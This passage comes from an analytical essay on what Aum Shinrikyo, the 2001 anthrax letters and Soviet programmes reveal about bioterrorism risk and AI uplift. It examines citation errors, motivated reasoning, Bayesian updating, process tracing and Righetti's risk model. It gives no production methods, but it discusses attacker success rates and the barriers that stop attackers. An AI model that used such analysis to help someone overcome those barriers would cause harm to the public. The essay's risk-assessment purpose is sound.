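| Anthrax letters | The attack took an army scientist with decades of experience, and only five people died. | Nobody knows how much skill it needed or how many people the sender wanted to kill. | One person working alone killed five people and escaped detection for years. | The FBI's suspect had authorised access to the bacteria and a laboratory, and no court tested the case. |
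| Norwegian bomber | He recommended biological weapons but apparently never had any. | There is no evidence that he tried to get them. | An amateur learned difficult technical work from the internet. | The work was chemistry, and nobody has counted the amateurs who gave up. |

Writers also often treat the existence of a programme as proof of more than it shows. Zanders (2000), in *The Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, warns that being certain a programme exists does not necessarily reveal anything about its capability, and uses Aum as his example. The Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat* nevertheless includes Aum's failed attacks in a list meant to show that the threat is real and growing. The attacks are evidence of intent, but the list does not distinguish intent from capability.

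### How false claims about Aum spread

Milton Leitenberg's 1999 article on Aum, the best-known study of how errors enter this literature, examines every allegation about the cult and biological weapons. According to its abstract, he found that each of the cult's reported efforts "either failed, or never existed at all" and documented "gross and gratuitous misinformation" about them. The article's notes cite a US Senate staff report, newspapers, popular books and science magazines, so the stories had circulated well beyond the tabloids.

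One of the most persistent errors was the claim that the cult had produced botulinum toxin. In 2018 Leitenberg recalled that innumerable reports had made this claim, "even in professional journals", although the cult never had the organism that makes the toxin. His information came from a single source, the chief toxicologist of the Tokyo region, but two later books by Japanese writers, a law professor and a government official, supported him, as did Nakagawa's account to Danzig's team.

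Errors like this spread because writers cite one another and seldom go back to the evidence. Ten articles that rely on the same mistaken source look like ten confirmations, so a reader who checks several becomes more confident for no good reason. In this case, both books that confirmed the correction were in Japanese, which few of the people repeating the story could read.

The claim that Aum Shinrikyo made botulinum toxin has been repeated since it was corrected. RANE's *Bioterrorism Sudden Death Overtime* (2007), an article from a company that sells risk analysis, says the cult released "massive quantities" of the toxin in 1990 without anyone outside the group noticing. This makes biological weapons look harder to build than the evidence shows, because it implies that a large amount of real poison had no effect. The same claim can also be used as a warning, since a cult that had made the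 toxin in bulk would have been close to a working weapon. CNAS, the think tank that published Danzig's study, has an account of the study's launch on its website (2011) that still calls the harmless liquid a member fell into "botulinum toxin".

People have also repeated false stories about groups other than Aum. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, quotes the terrorism researcher John Parachini, who found that several cases often cited by journalists and scholars "proved to be apocryphal". Leitenberg reported in 2011 that later studies had examined more than a dozen terrorist groups that the press had linked to chemical or biological weapons, and that none of the groups had tried to produce a biological agent.

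He also traced one error from a laboratory to the United Nations. In 2003 a quick test at a London flat suggested that a group of suspects had ricin. Government scientists then ran 20 more specific tests and concluded that there was none, but a colleague who dealt with the public misunderstood the result and told the police and the press that there were traces. Two years later the error became part of a warning from UN investigators to the Security Council, which said that groups associated with al-Qaeda in Britain and Jordan had come close to attacks with weapons of mass destruction.

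### Slips in recent writing

In September, a footnote in Amodei's January 2026 essay still wrongly described Seiichi Endo as "the leader of Aum Shinrikyo". Asahara led the cult, and Endo was a virologist in it. The error matters more than a wrong name usually would, because readers who think Endo was in charge will not see how bad leadership could have contributed to the failure.

The forum post repeats an older claim, which the FBI had rejected, that the anthrax spores in the 2001 letters were treated with additives, and infers from it that the sender had highly specialised expertise. This inference supports the barrier reading, while the post as a whole argues for the warning reading. Because the error does not help the post's argument, careless copying is a likelier explanation than bias.

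Some sources also get dates wrong. The Heritage Foundation's list puts the attempted anthrax release in Tokyo in 1994 instead of 1993. The error matters only as a sign that the compiler relied on second-hand accounts.

Qualifications also disappear over time, even from careful work. Leitenberg wrote in 2005 that nobody could judge what the letters meant for terrorism until the FBI had identified the sender. By 2009 he thought it almost certain that the sender was a fully trained American scientist, and in 2011 he called the FBI's identification of Ivins "plausible and likely". In his 2018 review he states as fact that a highly trained researcher at the leading American biodefence laboratory prepared and sent the bacteria. The main official contribution between 2011 and 2018 was the 2014 audit, which criticised the FBI's scientific evidence. Leitenberg may well be right about Ivins, but his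 wording strengthened more than the evidence did.

### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more or less strictly depending on whether the conclusion it supports is welcome. Ziva Kunda's review of psychological research, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), separates the wish to reach an accurate conclusion from the wish to reach a particular one. Kunda argued that people who want a particular conclusion cannot simply believe what they like, because they also want a justification that would persuade an impartial observer. So they search their memories for supporting facts and choose rules for weighing evidence that favour the conclusion they want.

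One of her own experiments illustrates this. Men and women read the same article, which claimed that caffeine was dangerous to women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine, and so had a reason to dislike the claim, found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Among the men, consumption made no such difference.

For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them in favour of the death penalty and half against it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so that differences in the quality of the methods could not explain which study students preferred. Both groups thought the study supporting their own view was better conducted and more convincing. Afterwards,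 both reported holding their original views more strongly.

The students reported how much their own views had changed, which is a weaker measure than comparing their opinions before and after. Someone with good grounds for a belief can also reasonably be stricter with a study that contradicts it, since the study may be mistaken. Lord and his colleagues accepted this, but thought the students went wrong by judging the evidence according to their beliefs and then using it to strengthen those same beliefs.

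The history of biological weapons leaves plenty of room for motivated reading. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous can decide that Aum's scientists were incompetent, so their failure is weak evidence, and then accept a bomb-maker's success as relevant to biology. Someone who expects the opposite can stress the scientists' university degrees and dismiss the bomb-maker because he was a chemist. Each judgement has some merit, but it is a sign of motivated reading when someone demands close relevance only from the cases that don't suit them.

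Motivated reasoning in opponents is easier to suspect than to prove. Amodei writes that sceptics first objected that chatbots offered nothing beyond what Google did, then "retreated" to the objection that they could not help with the whole process, which implies that the sceptics were defending a conclusion whatever the evidence. Some may have done that, but others never made the first objection. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, that written information was not enough. It is also honest reasoning to drop a refuted objection and keep a better one.

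### Near misses

A near miss is an event that did little or no harm but that people think came close to doing much more. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin tested how people respond to near misses in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012). Their experiments used scenarios such as a household deciding whether to leave before a hurricane, a cruise in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened weakened or reversed this effect and made people more willing to take precautions.

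Writers on Aum use both descriptions. RANE describes large releases in 1990 that nobody noticed, and presents the attacks as a disaster that did not occur. Bleek emphasises in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult, which makes each failure look like a step towards something worse. Stern writes in *Weapons of Mass Impact* that no terrorist had killed large numbers of people with chemical or biological agents, but that Aum "came close" in March 1995. Her example is again the sarin attack, for which she gives early figures of 11 dead and more than 600 people in hospital.

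The experiments do not show which description of Aum is right. Tinsley and her colleagues define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster and by luck did not. The Kameido release does not qualify, because the cult used a strain that could not have killed anyone, and several other things would also have had to be different for it to cause a disaster. The subway attack fits much better, since the cult had destroyed its purer sarin only two months earlier. The Sverdlovsk leak also fits much better if Hymans is right that many more people would have died in different weather. Applying the term to all three events overstates the danger that Aum's germs posed, but refusing to use it at all would miss the serious warnings in the other two.

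### Accusations of interest

Each side also accuses the other of profiting from its opinion, an accusation older than the debate about AI. Leitenberg calculated in 2009 that the United States had authorised $57 billion for biological defence since the anthrax letters. He blamed a few vocal campaigners, backed by one or two private foundations, and wrote that the officials, institutes and contractors who received the money were now calling for more. He quoted the terrorism expert Bruce Hoffman, who called the subject "a cash cow". The Carnegie Endowment (2006), a foreign policy think tank, had praised Leitenberg's work for countering exaggeration and quoted his charge that the risk had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated". Leitenberg has good evidence for the exaggeration and the incentives. Intent is harder to show, because people whose work depends on a threat often sincerely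 believe in it.

Leitenberg thinks the warnings themselves did harm. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote that his side had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". Leitenberg infers that American alarm provoked the group's interest and would be largely to blame for any future attack. One memo is weak evidence for his conclusion, since al-Qaeda might have had the idea anyway. But it is a reason to be careful about publicizing claims that a new technology makes such weapons easy to produce.

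AI companies face two opposite accusations, one of which is that they exaggerate the danger. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to bring about regulation that would favour it. Amodei gives a partial answer in his essay, which is that the two state laws Anthropic supported exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption protects small competitors, but it doesn't address the suggestion that warning that a product might help terrorists also advertises how powerful it is.

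Others suspect the companies of playing the danger down, since precautions cost money. Some of the evidence comes from Amodei, who writes that the classifiers that block dangerous answers cut into Anthropic's margins and that nothing obliges any company to keep them. He believes that the trillions of dollars at stake make even simple rules hard to pass, and that the least responsible companies oppose regulation most strongly. Commercial sceptics therefore have an obvious financial interest in doubting the danger. Academic sceptics have a smaller interest, because changing their minds would be awkward after years of arguing that these weapons are very hard to make. On the sceptics' side, Olvera similarly complains that advocacy groups dwell on worst cases.

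These charges may all be partly true, but they don't settle the question about biology, as Danzig's study of Aum shows. The study acknowledges grants from the Sloan Foundation, whose funding of conferences on bioterrorism Leitenberg criticised. At the time of publication, the team that wrote it included a consultant on terrorism to the American government and a scientist at Battelle, a defence contractor. Leitenberg had attacked both Danzig's earlier scenarios and Battelle's risk assessments. Despite connections that might suggest a motive to exaggerate the cult's abilities, the study provided some of the best evidence that the cult's biological attacks had all failed, and it confirmed much of what Leitenberg had been saying since 1999. These interests may have influenced its closing warning that the failures should not reassure anyone, but readers can assess that warning against the study's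 interviews.

A writer's interests matter more when readers have to take the writer's word for something. Anybody can check whether Endo led Aum, so Amodei's position at Anthropic is irrelevant to that question. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the company's internal measurements of uplift, so his position is a reason to want independent tests of them. He seems to agree, writing that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger" as well. A foundation worried about biological attacks can also distort the debate without corrupting anybody, if it mostly funds people who already share its worry.

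### When both sides are reasoning honestly

Two people can read the same history carefully and impartially and still disagree because they began with different assumptions. Suppose one thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that biological weapons are extremely hard to make, and the other thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. They agree that a failure like Aum's would be twice as likely if the work were extremely hard. After learning of Aum's failure, the first should be about 89 per cent confident and the second about 33 per cent. Both have moved in the same direction by the correct amount but remain far apart. The students in the death penalty experiment moved in opposite directions, which is much harder to defend.

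The starting assumptions are often reasonable given each person's experience. A laboratory scientist who has watched good students fail for months will expect the work to be difficult. Someone who has spent ten years watching AI models pass tests that experts thought they would fail will be wary of any claim that a barrier is permanent. Learning from their work doesn't make either of them biased, though both may give that experience too much weight outside their own field.

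Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve rather than about the three cases. In his essay, Amodei assumes that AI much more capable than today's has a good chance of arriving within a few years, and he attributes most objections to a failure to appreciate how fast the technology is improving. A sceptic who expects slower progress could accept his account of Aum, apart from the error in Endo's title, and still think the danger remote, so further research on Aum would not narrow their disagreement.

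## How to draw a sound inference from these cases

People who start from different assumptions can still set out their reasoning clearly enough to see where they disagree. Political scientists and risk analysts have developed methods for this because they often have to learn from a few events that nobody can repeat. These methods help most with inferring what somebody with a chatbot might do from what happened to Aum Shinrikyo, a step that writers on AI and biological weapons tend to rush.

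### Six rules in working order

An inference from these cases should first specify the actor, the type of agent and the barrier. "A rich cult failed to make an anthrax weapon because it had no bacteriologist" is easier to test than "Aum shows that bioterrorism is hard" because it specifies all three. Naming the agent also helps avoid treating deaths from sarin as evidence about germs, or the anthrax letters as evidence about pandemics.

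The next step is to write down the strongest rival explanation in words its supporters would accept. Someone who thinks Aum's biological weapons program failed because it lacked information should compare that explanation with lack of practice and with bad leadership, since informed people hold both views. Comparing it only with bad luck would make the test too easy.

The next step is to ask how probable the evidence would be under each explanation. People often ask only whether a fact fits their own view. Endo's training in viruses rather than bacteria fits the idea that he lacked information, but it fits a lack of practice equally well, so it doesn't help us choose between them. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of one means the evidence doesn't favor either explanation.

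Analysts should include cases that are evidence against their conclusion, and decide what counts as a case before looking at how each one ended. An analyst who cites the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk to show that people need experienced teachers should also mention the volunteers in the 2025 trial who learned to grow human cells without one.

Laboratory tests on a stored sample are better evidence than a prisoner's memory, which is better evidence than an article that repeats somebody else's summary of it. Books that all take a number from Alibek count as one source for it. The analyst also has only an account of an event, and should ask how probable that account would be under each explanation. If Endo's colleagues would have blamed him whatever had gone wrong, their blaming him is very weak evidence that he was at fault.

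Finally, anyone applying a historical case to a different actor or period should justify doing so by listing the differences between the case and the present concern, and saying whether each one raises or lowers the risk. A lone attacker today would have less money and fewer helpers than Aum, but would also have an AI system to consult and would not need to please a leader like Asahara. Where nobody can tell whether a difference raises or lowers the risk, the range of estimates should be wider.

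### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Hypothesis A is that groups like Aum fail mainly because they lack practice. Hypothesis B is that they fail mainly because they lack information, which a chatbot might supply. An analyst who favours neither gives each a 50 per cent chance.

The analyst first judges that Aum's failure was 95 per cent probable if A is true and 90 per cent probable if B is true. Both figures are high because a group that lacks either thing will probably fail. To update, the analyst multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the failure under that hypothesis, which gives 0.475 for A and 0.45 for B. A's share of the total is about 51 per cent, so Aum's failure, the most famous fact in the debate, has raised the analyst's probability for A by about one percentage point.

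The five-year delay at Stepnogorsk is more informative, because the staff there had full protocols. The analyst judges that such a delay was 60 per cent probable if practice is the main obstacle and 10 per cent probable if information is. The likelihood ratio is therefore six, which raises the probability of A to about 86 per cent.

| Evidence (all numbers invented) | Probability if practice was missing (A) | Probability if information was missing (B) | Chance that A is true afterwards |
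|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 50% |
| Aum's failure | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Five-year delay despite full protocols | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| The same delay, with an even chance that it says nothing about small groups | – | – | 69% |

But Stepnogorsk was a state factory, and the hypotheses are about groups like Aum. Suppose there is only an even chance that what held back the factory would also hold back a small group. The probability of A is 86 per cent if it would, and stays at 51 per cent if it would not, because the delay is then irrelevant. The average is about 69 per cent, assuming the delay was equally likely in either case. If the chance that the comparison holds were only one in four, the probability of A would be about 60 per cent.

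Counting evidence twice can distort the result as much as omitting a discount. Suppose the analyst read another scholar's account of the same delay, based on similar interviews, and treated it as new evidence with the same ratio of six. The probability of A would rise from 86 to 97 per cent, although the second account added no information.

Leaving out a rival hypothesis does similar damage. An analyst might add hypothesis C, that bad organisation is the main obstacle, and give all three equal starting probabilities. If Aum's failure was 99 per cent probable under C and the Soviet delay 40 per cent probable, A finishes at 54 per cent instead of 86, before any discount for the state programme. A is still about six times as probable as B, but C is now a serious competitor.

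The arithmetic cannot make invented numbers true, but it can show two opponents which number they disagree about. A critic might say that protocols always omit small details, so a five-year delay was 30 per cent probable even if information was the main obstacle. On that view, A reaches only 68 per cent before the discount, and the two opponents can examine what the Soviet visitors taught the staff.

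### Why a case cannot raise concern whichever way it ends

Some people would find Aum alarming whatever had happened. They respond to the cult's failure by saying that a similar group will do better next time, but if it had succeeded, they would have said that the danger was proven. Someone who knows in advance that either outcome will make them more worried should be more worried already.

In probability theory, the expected change in a belief, before the evidence arrives, is zero. In the worked example, the analyst who starts at even odds expects Aum to fail with a probability of 92.5 per cent, the average of 95 and 90. Failure would raise the belief in A by about 1.35 percentage points. Success would have been 5 per cent probable under A and 10 per cent under B, so it would have lowered the belief in A from 50 per cent to about 33, a fall of nearly 17 points. The rise and the fall cancel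 out exactly when each is weighted by its probability.

The same rule applies to sceptics. If they count Aum's failure as proof that the work is very hard, they would also have had to count a success as evidence that it is easier, rather than dismiss it as the luck of an unusually rich cult. The more confidently someone expected Aum to fail, the less its failure should change their mind.

A case can still raise concern about one thing while lowering it about another. To use invented numbers again, an analyst before 1995 might have expected one serious attempt every 50 years, with a 20 per cent chance of success. After learning about Aum, the analyst might expect one every 30 years, with a 15 per cent chance of success. The yearly risk of a successful attack would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 per cent because the analyst learned that a group had tried, even though its failure made each attempt seem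 less likely to succeed. A success would have raised the estimate further, so the rule still holds.

### Process tracing

Process tracing tests explanations of a single case by asking what intermediate evidence each one predicts. In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted these tests into four kinds. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, arranges the four by whether an explanation must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

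Endo's training in the wrong field slightly supports the claim that Aum's biological programme failed because its staff lacked information that an AI adviser could have given them. It doesn't prove the claim, which could be true even if Endo had trained in the right field. Van Evera called this kind of evidence a "straw in the wind".

An explanation has to pass a "hoop" test, but passing does not confirm it. If missing information caused Aum's failure, its staff must have lacked knowledge that other people had and that mattered to the work. This explanation barely passes, because Danzig and colleagues found that the cult had little trouble getting relevant information, though Sandbrink reports that Endo misunderstood a basic point. The claim that an adviser would have helped faces a hoop test too, since Aum's leaders would have had to act on good advice. The evidence gives little reason to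 think they would have, though the best of it comes from the chemical programme.

A "smoking gun" is evidence that confirms an explanation if found but weakens it only somewhat if missing, such as a laboratory diary in which work stops over a question and resumes as soon as somebody answers it. The interviews with cult members contain no such clear moment. That counts only modestly against the claim, because a secret programme may keep poor records and the police had little interest in the cult's.

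"Doubly decisive" evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. For Aum, it would mean observing the same group attempt the same work with and without an adviser, which is impossible. Randomised trials come closest, but their participants are volunteers in a well-run laboratory.

Collier warns against using the four categories rigidly, because the same fact can be a strong or weak test depending on what the researcher already knows. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, describes the tests as drawing informally on Bayesian logic, which the worked example also used. Suppose an explanation has an even chance of being true, and a piece of evidence is 95 per cent probable if the explanation is true and 50 per cent probable if it is false. Finding the evidence raises the chance only to 66 per cent, but failing to find it lowers the chance to 9 per cent, so the evidence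 works as a hoop test. Now suppose the evidence is 30 per cent probable if the explanation is true and 2 per cent probable if it is false. Finding it raises the chance from even to 94 per cent, but failing to find it lowers the chance only to 42 per cent, so it works as a smoking-gun test.

In a note added in 2019, Collier credits Sherry Zaks with pointing out that rival explanations need not exclude one another. A lack of practice, a lack of information and bad leadership may all have contributed to Aum's failure, and if they did, evidence for one does not count against the others. An analyst who treats the three as competing explanations, as in the worked example, is looking for the main cause, but identifying that cause does not show whether Aum would have succeeded without it.

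### "Aum with an AI adviser" as a counterfactual

The debate about AI depends heavily on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. The question is whether Aum's biological attacks would have killed people if the group had had an AI adviser. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, observed that scholars with few cases regularly test their ideas against imagined cases in which the supposed cause is absent, although the standing of this method is unclear. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six standards for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones.

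Their standard of clarity requires the writer to specify what changes and what follows from it. "Aum with an AI adviser" could mean a chatbot from 2023 or one from 2026, with its safeguards on or off, advising Endo or Asahara. The result could be one completed laboratory step or thousands of deaths. Sandbrink's paper meets this standard much better than his question in Vox.

The assumptions linking the change to the result must also be compatible with one another and with the change itself. If the cult had an AI system, other people presumably had one too, including the police and the health officials who left the Kameido samples untested. A writer who gives 2020s technology to the cult in 1993 but to nobody else has assumed part of the answer.

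Tetlock and Belkin also ask for consistency with the historical record, which means changing as few established facts as possible. An AI adviser in 1990 does badly on this test, because it would require rewriting about thirty years of computing history. Scholars sometimes allow such "miracle" counterfactuals as aids to thought, but a smaller change would be better evidence. For example, a bacteriologist abroad could have answered Endo's letters and never told the police. This correspondent would resemble a chatbot, able to supply information but not to work with Endo in the laboratory. A bacteriologist who joined the cult would be an equally small change but a misleading comparison, because a recruit would also bring hands-on laboratory skill.

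The correspondent might have corrected a misunderstanding. Endo would still have had to learn the practical work, get honest results from frightened colleagues and persuade Asahara to wait. The correspondent's letters might therefore have improved the cult's chances without making success likely, and an AI adviser available at any hour might have improved them more.

A counterfactual should also fit well-established theory, so anyone who claims that advice alone would have made Aum succeed has to explain why full protocols were not enough at Stepnogorsk. It should fit established statistical patterns too. The 2025 trial is the nearest thing to such a pattern, and it counts against the idea that a chatbot of that period would have made success nearly certain. The comparison is loose, however, because Endo was better trained than the volunteers and newer models make fewer errors.

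The last criterion is what Tetlock and Belkin call projectability, which requires the principle behind a counterfactual to have consequences that people can check elsewhere. If an adviser would have made the difference for Endo, scientists working outside their own specialities today should do much better at harmless tasks with AI than without it. Researchers could test that, and the result would be more useful than further argument about what Endo might have done.

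### Learning from very few events

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, examines how organisations learn when they have hardly any past examples. They can study a rare event in more detail, recording many aspects of it and several interpretations, as Danzig's interviewers did with Aum. They can also consider imagined events and events that nearly happened, as airlines do when they study near-collisions as well as crashes. March and his colleagues treat what happened as one draw from the many things that could have happened, so someone who learns only from the actual result gives too much weight to chance.

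They also distinguish between interpretations that everyone in an organisation shares and interpretations that are correct. Members of a group can agree on the lesson of a rare event because they talk to each other, and there may never be enough further events to show them they are wrong. The views that Aum only lacked expertise and that Aum proves biological weapons are too hard to make could both persist among people who seldom meet anyone who disagrees.

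Studying one case in more detail does not show how common its features are. Twenty facts about Asahara's leadership show very little about how often violent groups are badly led, because they all concern one leader. Imagined events can reveal possibilities that an analyst had overlooked, but they cannot show how frequent those possibilities are, because they depend on the beliefs of the person imagining them.

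Estimates based on small counts are also less certain than they seem. If a record contains two relevant events in 30 years, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number in such a period runs from about 0.25 to about 7.

### How Righetti's model uses history

Righetti applies these rules most explicitly. He names the actor (one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation), the agent (a virus that spreads between people) and the barriers that AI might lower. He then estimates six quantities and multiplies them: the number of people with the relevant education and enough money, the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it did.

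The table gives the yearly chance of such an epidemic before any new precautions. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Each figure for the reviewers is the group's median answer.

| Who made the estimate | Today | If AI gave strong laboratory and planning help |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| The six subject experts alone | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |

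The ranges in the two columns overlap, but this doesn't mean that AI might have no effect. Much of the uncertainty comes from quantities that appear in both columns, such as how many people want to start an epidemic. If Righetti has set that number too high, both of his estimates are too high, but the ratio between them changes much less.

The model uses case studies in three places. One is its estimate of perseverance, which affects how many people would succeed in the laboratory. Rose Hadshar, who compiled a database for Righetti, used public reports to estimate how many months each of a small number of past plots had taken. The plots included bombings as well as biological cases, so Righetti compared the results with other evidence on terrorists' preparations, a survey of forecasters, and studies of diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He settled on a rule that about half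 of the people still trying give up each time the required effort doubles. Under this rule, about 16 per cent of those who put in a month would last six months and 8 per cent would last a year.

Righetti also uses past cases to estimate how many people would overcome the practical obstacles. One database lists 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 (45 per cent) succeeded. Among individuals seeking biological agents, 10 out of 48 succeeded (21 per cent), about half the overall rate. He notes that such lists probably miss many failures, which would make the true rate lower still. He then raises his estimate because anyone who had managed the laboratory work would probably be unusually capable.

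The historical record matters most for estimating motive, which is also where it is least helpful. Hadshar found about two cases in recent decades of people with science degrees who might have chosen a contagious agent if they had been able to, or roughly 0.01 attempts a year per million such people. Righetti compared this with attempts to assassinate American presidents, which come to about 0.1 per million, and chose 0.03 for science graduates. Any claim about what those two people would have done with more ability is counterfactual, so a central number in the model depends partly on the kind of claim that Tetlock and Belkin wanted writers to test.

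Righetti acknowledges that foiled or abandoned plots may never reach a public database. He counts about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told him that the true number was above ten a year. If attempts with viruses went unrecorded to the same extent, his rate for motive would be far too low. He also cites Ivins when explaining why trained biologists might be more likely to attempt an attack. If the FBI was wrong about Ivins, he loses the best-known example for that argument, though he also reasons that people are more likely to try something they expect to succeed at.

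The estimated effect of AI comes from Righetti's scenario, not from the cases. In that scenario, an extra 10 per cent of science graduates can make a virus, which raises the number of capable people about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly risk rises only sevenfold, because the newly capable are less likely than trained biologists to want an epidemic. Righetti also assumes that everyone except the trained biologists would be twice as willing to try once they knew that AI improved their chances. Neither Aum nor the letters provides evidence for that doubling. Without that assumption, the risk with AI would be about 40 per cent lower on his rounded figures.

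Righetti's 11 reviewers included Kathleen Vogel and Rocco Casagrande, whose views differ widely. He advised the reviewers to spend about five hours on their estimates, and their final answers could depart from the model. But they had read a draft containing his numbers, so their agreement with him is weaker support than it looks. People tend to stay near an estimate they have seen, a bias psychologists call anchoring. The middle answers also hide sharp disagreement, since some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

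*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check on Righetti's figures, because the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters it surveyed had not seen them. On motive, their estimates of how many science graduates per million would make an attempt each year ranged from below 0.01 to about 100. Righetti suspected that some had misread the question, and gave more weight to the historical comparisons. This is reasonable, but it means his own judgement, informed by a few cases, decided one of the most important numbers in the model.

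Events are unlikely to show soon whether he is right. If the true risk were 1 per cent a year, there would still be a 90 per cent chance of ten years without such an epidemic. If it were 0.15 per cent, the chance would be about 98.5 per cent. Ten years without one would therefore favour the lower figure only slightly, and it would take nearly 130 to favour it by three to one. Researchers can check parts of the model much sooner. Laboratory trials can measure how many people succeed with and without AI, and Righetti suggests that government agencies with private information may be able to narrow the estimates of motive.
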